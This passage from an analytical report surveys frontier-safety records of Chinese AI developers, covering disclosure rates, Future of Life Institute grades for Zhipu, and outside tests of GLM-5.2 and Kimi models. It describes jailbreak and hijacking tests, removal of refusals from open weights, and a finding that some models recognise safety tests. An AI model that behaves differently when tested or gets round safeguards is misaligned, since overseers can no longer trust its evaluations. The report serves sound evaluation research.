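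Yang, Jiang and Wang have no established statement on frontier risk comparable to Tang's. They may well have made one, since Chinese founders often explain their thinking in long podcasts and interviews that never appear in English. A ChinaTalk contributor describes the heads of Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot as "genuinely ideologically committed to open source", which suggests that Yang has a considered view on releasing weights. But this is an outsider's description, and someone committed to openness could be very concerned about severe risks or hardly concerned at all.

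Jiang's StepFun co-founder, Zhu Yibo, signed the Shanghai Consensus on deceptive and uncontrollable AI, but that doesn't establish Jiang's opinion. Any statement from Baichuan needs especially close reading, because a medical AI company is likely to use "safety" to mean accurate diagnoses and confidential patient records.

### How many founders have been silent

The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in October 2026 that the founders or chief executives of five of nine leading Chinese developers had said nothing publicly about frontier safety. The total alone does not identify the five, and only Zhipu's status is fairly easy to infer. It is probably not one of them, because Tang's letter, which discusses superalignment, appeared in full in the Chinese press three months before the count.

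The others depend on the rules for counting:

| Company | What bears on the count | Would it break the silence? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Tang's letter; Zhang's part in the Beijing meeting | Yes |
| 01.AI | Lee's books | Yes for autonomous weapons; doubtful if only statements since 01.AI's founding count |
| StepFun | Zhu's signature on the Shanghai Consensus | Only if a co-founder's signature counts |
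| MiniMax | Yan's 2025 keynote and 2026 letter | Probably not |
| Moonshot | No established statement | Unclear |
| Baichuan | No established statement | Unclear |

01.AI and Baichuan may not be in the sample, because both had moved far from training the largest models. The finding is plausible for the rest, but it covers only what leaders say in public, which doesn't show whether their companies have capable testing teams.

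### The call for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. According to 罗's summary, he proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, coordination within the industry, and then between countries. He was worried about recent cyberattacks by AI agents and about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon expressed support.

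None of the six startups' founders is known to have replied to Amodei's essay. Zhipu announced its $5 billion fundraising the next day, but a deal of that size takes longer than a day to arrange, so it was not a response. Tang's letter, which came two months before the essay, is a better guide to how Tang might respond. It treats self-training as a goal and the arrival of superintelligence as irreversible, which makes it hard to imagine Tang agreeing to slow down. Still, Tang might have supported parts of the proposal, such as outside evaluators.

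Founders also had little to gain that week from airing any doubts about the pace of development. Amodei had asked Washington in his essay to stop selling advanced chips to China, so a Chinese founder who endorsed it would have appeared to support cutting off their own company's supply. The mood among Chinese engineers was also hostile. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, describes a viral post by a DeepSeek researcher who compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Online comments overwhelmingly supported the researcher.

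Others in China did reply. The commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). A foreign ministry spokesperson warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Global Times, *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown*, 2026). Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, argued that Chinese developers should catch up first and would then recognise the same risks as their American competitors (快科技, *美国巨头们呼吁放缓AI开发*, 2026). At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, the computer scientist Gao Wen opposed a general slowdown but accepted limits on systems that could rewrite their own goals, while Gong Ke, who heads an AI strategy institute, called for mandatory incident reports (Kanchwala, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic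 & OpenAI To Slow Down*).

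## What the companies have published and what outside testers found

Chinese AI developers seldom publish safety results for their models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found a published safety result for 31 of them (3.6%). The developer published a result at or before launch for only nine models (1.1%).

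Zhipu has the fullest record of the six startups, but it told outside assessors in 2026 that it still had no published safety framework. In August it withheld the weights of a new model pending safety testing. In October Moonshot went further in one respect by removing material on cyberattacks from a model's training data.

### How often the companies publish results

In *Beijing will not pace the frontier*, SemiAnalysis counted a result only if it could match the result to a specific model, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). A general statement that a company tests its models would not count. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably came with some statement about safety but no result for that model.

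The five startups in the sample, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun and DeepSeek, had published results for 20 of their 317 releases, or about 6%. Four much larger companies, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, had published results for 11 of their 540 releases, or about 2%. Only Zhipu had at least one result for every year since 2022.

These figures cover only what the companies have disclosed, and the companies may have run many more tests in private. They have almost certainly run some, because registering a chatbot requires testing, but the required tests mostly concern forbidden content and the companies don't have to publish the results.

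The 3.6% figure also makes the record look somewhat worse than it is. An average of 95 releases per company suggests that many of the 857 are small or slightly altered versions of the same model, and few developers would write a safety report for each. It is harder to excuse publishing only nine results at or before launch, because a report that comes out a month later is too late for people who download an open-weight model on its first day.

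SemiAnalysis left out 01.AI and Baichuan, so its count doesn't show what either has published. If it used the same nine companies to count silent founders, the five it found don't include Kai-Fu Lee or Wang Xiaochuan.

### Zhipu's grades in the AI Safety Index

Zhipu is the only one of the six startups in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, using fixed standards but choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades.

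Zhipu scored 0.88 out of 4.3, a D-, down from a D in the previous edition. It came fifth, behind Meta and 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud. Anthropic came first with only a C+.

| Area | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- (Anthropic) |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- (Anthropic) |
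| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B (Anthropic) |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ (Anthropic) |

"Existential safety" covers a company's preparations for AI that could escape human control. Zhipu did best on current harms, where the experts relied heavily on public tests of model behavior, and beat Meta, which got a D-. Zhipu did worst where the experts needed documents from the company. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell a company that does little from one that discloses little, and either would explain an F in risk assessment.

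The grade for safety frameworks is less ambiguous, because Zhipu itself chose the answer "No official Safety Framework published (yet)" when asked about the status of its framework. The institute's 2025 assessment had credited Zhipu with a published framework, but the company's own later answer is better evidence. By June 2026 Zhipu was therefore about 16 months late with the document it had promised at Seoul. The experts still gave it a D- instead of an F, partly because it had signed safety pledges and had a dedicated safety team.

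MiniMax and 01.AI made the same promise, but it is unclear whether either has published a framework, or whether Zhipu has done so since June 2026.

### What Zhipu told the institute

Zhipu was the only one of the three Chinese companies in the index to answer the survey. Its answers include more information about who works on safety there than its annual disclosures do, but the institute could not verify the answers.

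Zhipu's Safety Center has more than ten full-time technical staff. The survey asked companies to distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research, such as studying how a model might deceive people. Zhipu described only product safety work: preventing users from getting around the model's refusals, building filters and controlling the online service. That July, Tang Jie promised large investments in interpretability, which Zhipu had not listed.

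The company also reported a formal emergency plan with a designated incident commander, staff on duty around the clock, a 24-hour line to government agencies, and at least one live drill in the past year. So at least one person at Zhipu has a defined safety role, though the public doesn't know who it is. Zhipu also said it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. A rollback would work for its own service but not for copies of GLM-5.2 on other people's computers.

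Zhipu's answers on testing were mixed:

- **Outside testers.** Zhipu had not commissioned any independent organisation to test its leading model for dangerous abilities before release.
- **Worst-case testing.** It had trained a model to perform better at dangerous tasks, to see how far someone else could push it. This kind of test is especially relevant to open weights, because anyone can retrain them. Zhipu selected deception and autonomy as the subject, but not biology, chemistry or cyberattacks.
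- **Telling the authorities.** It had a written policy of notifying a regulator if a model exceeded the company's limit for unacceptable risk. Without a published framework, outsiders can't tell where that limit is.

When asked, Zhipu said it had an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence controllable. It said it had not published the plan because the field was developing quickly and many uncertainties remained.

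The experts were unimpressed, and the report accuses Zhipu of "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI, on the grounds that it defers entirely to government guidance. The same passage appears word for word in the recommendations for Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, neither of which answered the survey. The criticism is too strong for Zhipu, which runs emergency drills and tests a model for deception, and which the report itself credits with "some proactive safety research".

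The institute noted in its December 2025 edition that Chinese rules give the country's companies a stronger baseline than their Western competitors on some indicators. But the charge concerns AI that might escape control, a risk the registration process hardly tests for. Zhipu's best answer would be the internal plan, which the experts could not grade because they hadn't seen it.

### Outside tests of GLM-5.2

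CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, about three weeks after the model's release. Zhipu had not reported any results of its own on the model's cyber abilities, its safeguards or its security when it works as an agent.

GLM-5.2 is good at hacking for an open model. CAISI rated its cyber abilities level with those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On one test of exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, against 38% for Claude Opus 4.8, 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview.

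Whether GLM-5.2 refused depended on how the request was presented. It refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers added publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. CAISI also gave it ten longer tasks that required it to work as an agent and exploit a software flaw but stated no intent to do harm, and it refused none of them.

Refusing that second kind of task also hinders people who defend computer systems, because they do similar work. But an attacker has no reason to announce a malicious purpose, so a safeguard that responds mainly to the wording of a request gives limited protection.

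GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI measured how often and in how much detail the model answered, not whether the answers were correct, so the results don't show how much the answers would help a would-be attacker.

GLM-5.2 did well against hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent reading it will follow them. None of the publicly available attacks succeeded. The model also resisted attacks developed by CAISI's automated system for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the closed American models. CAISI works for a government competing with China over AI, so the fact that it reported results in Zhipu's favour makes the unfavourable ones more credible.

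CAISI tested the American models with their public filters switched on, but it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and did not test Zhipu's online service, which may have extra filters. The results may therefore make Zhipu's service look less safe than it is, but they are fair for the open weights, which come without such filters. They may also understate the danger of the open weights, since CAISI did not test versions with the refusals removed.

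SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it.

The two sets of results are compatible. SaferAI's cyber finding matches CAISI's results on the longer tasks, and most of the refusals CAISI recorded were of openly malicious requests. GLM-5.2 has some safeguards, but they did little in the tests that most resembled real technical work.

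### The delayed weights of GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced its next model on 14 August 2026 under the title "GLM-5.3: Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities". All the gains came from further training of the base model behind GLM-5.2, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). A model can therefore become noticeably better at hacking within two months without a larger base model.

This time Zhipu did not release the weights at launch. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that it planned to wait two weeks while it carried out safety evaluations. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributed the delay to the model's greater skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Zhipu also issued an evaluation note with the model.

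This is the clearest known case of Zhipu changing a release because of a frontier risk. It also improves on GLM-5.2, for which Zhipu had reported no cyber results.

But Zhipu announced the release date along with the delay. noze quotes the company as saying, "We will release the weights in two weeks after launch". A company that expected its tests might block a release would have made the date depend on the results. Zhipu's model page, *GLM-5.3*, now gives instructions for running the model locally, so the delay was temporary. It is unclear who at Zhipu ordered the delay, or what result would have led the company to withhold the weights.

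### Moonshot's filtered model

Moonshot, by contrast, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. Kimi K3, from the previous generation, had roughly tied with Zhipu's best model, GLM-5.3, on a set of general ability tests, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports the results of Moonshot's own hacking test. The filtered model scored 81%, against 90.5% for an unfiltered version and 33% for its predecessor.

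For open-weight models, filtering the training data has an advantage over teaching the model to refuse. Anyone who removes the refusals can reach knowledge the model still has, but they would have to teach it anything it never learned, which takes data and skill. Filtering also meant that Moonshot gave up some performance it could have used to market the model.

The effect was small, however. The unfiltered version gained 57.5 percentage points over the predecessor, and the filtered version gained 48, more than four fifths as much. This is likely because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot had strong reason to keep improving. The released model is much better at hacking than the one it replaced, and anyone has been able to download it since 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

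Moonshot has not published the test, so outsiders can't check whether the tasks resemble real attacks, or whether the lost 9.5 points came from the most dangerous tasks or the easiest. A public test would help if it measured hacking knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December that combines four public evaluations with one of its own. The index measures how well a model refuses harmful requests while answering harmless ones, so it could not confirm that Kimi K3.1 Pro knows less about hacking.

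Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports Neo Research's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro and an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.6, can recognise safety tests. A model that recognises a test might refuse more often during it than in ordinary use. The finding doesn't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro did so, but it is a reason to treat any single score with caution.

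Moonshot is not among the known signatories of the Seoul or AIIA commitments, but it altered a leading model to reduce a severe risk. Someone there had the authority to accept a weaker product for safety. It is unclear whether that was Yang Zhilin, a safety lead or the team that trained the model.

### CAICT's tests

CAICT tested 15 models in July 2025, including four of Zhipu's. Zhipu's models have therefore been through government testing in both China and the United States, which is unusual for a startup. But the Chinese results are a poor guide to Zhipu's current models. The tests came 11 months before GLM-5.2, and Zhipu's models have since become much better at the cyber tasks that worried its own staff in August 2026.
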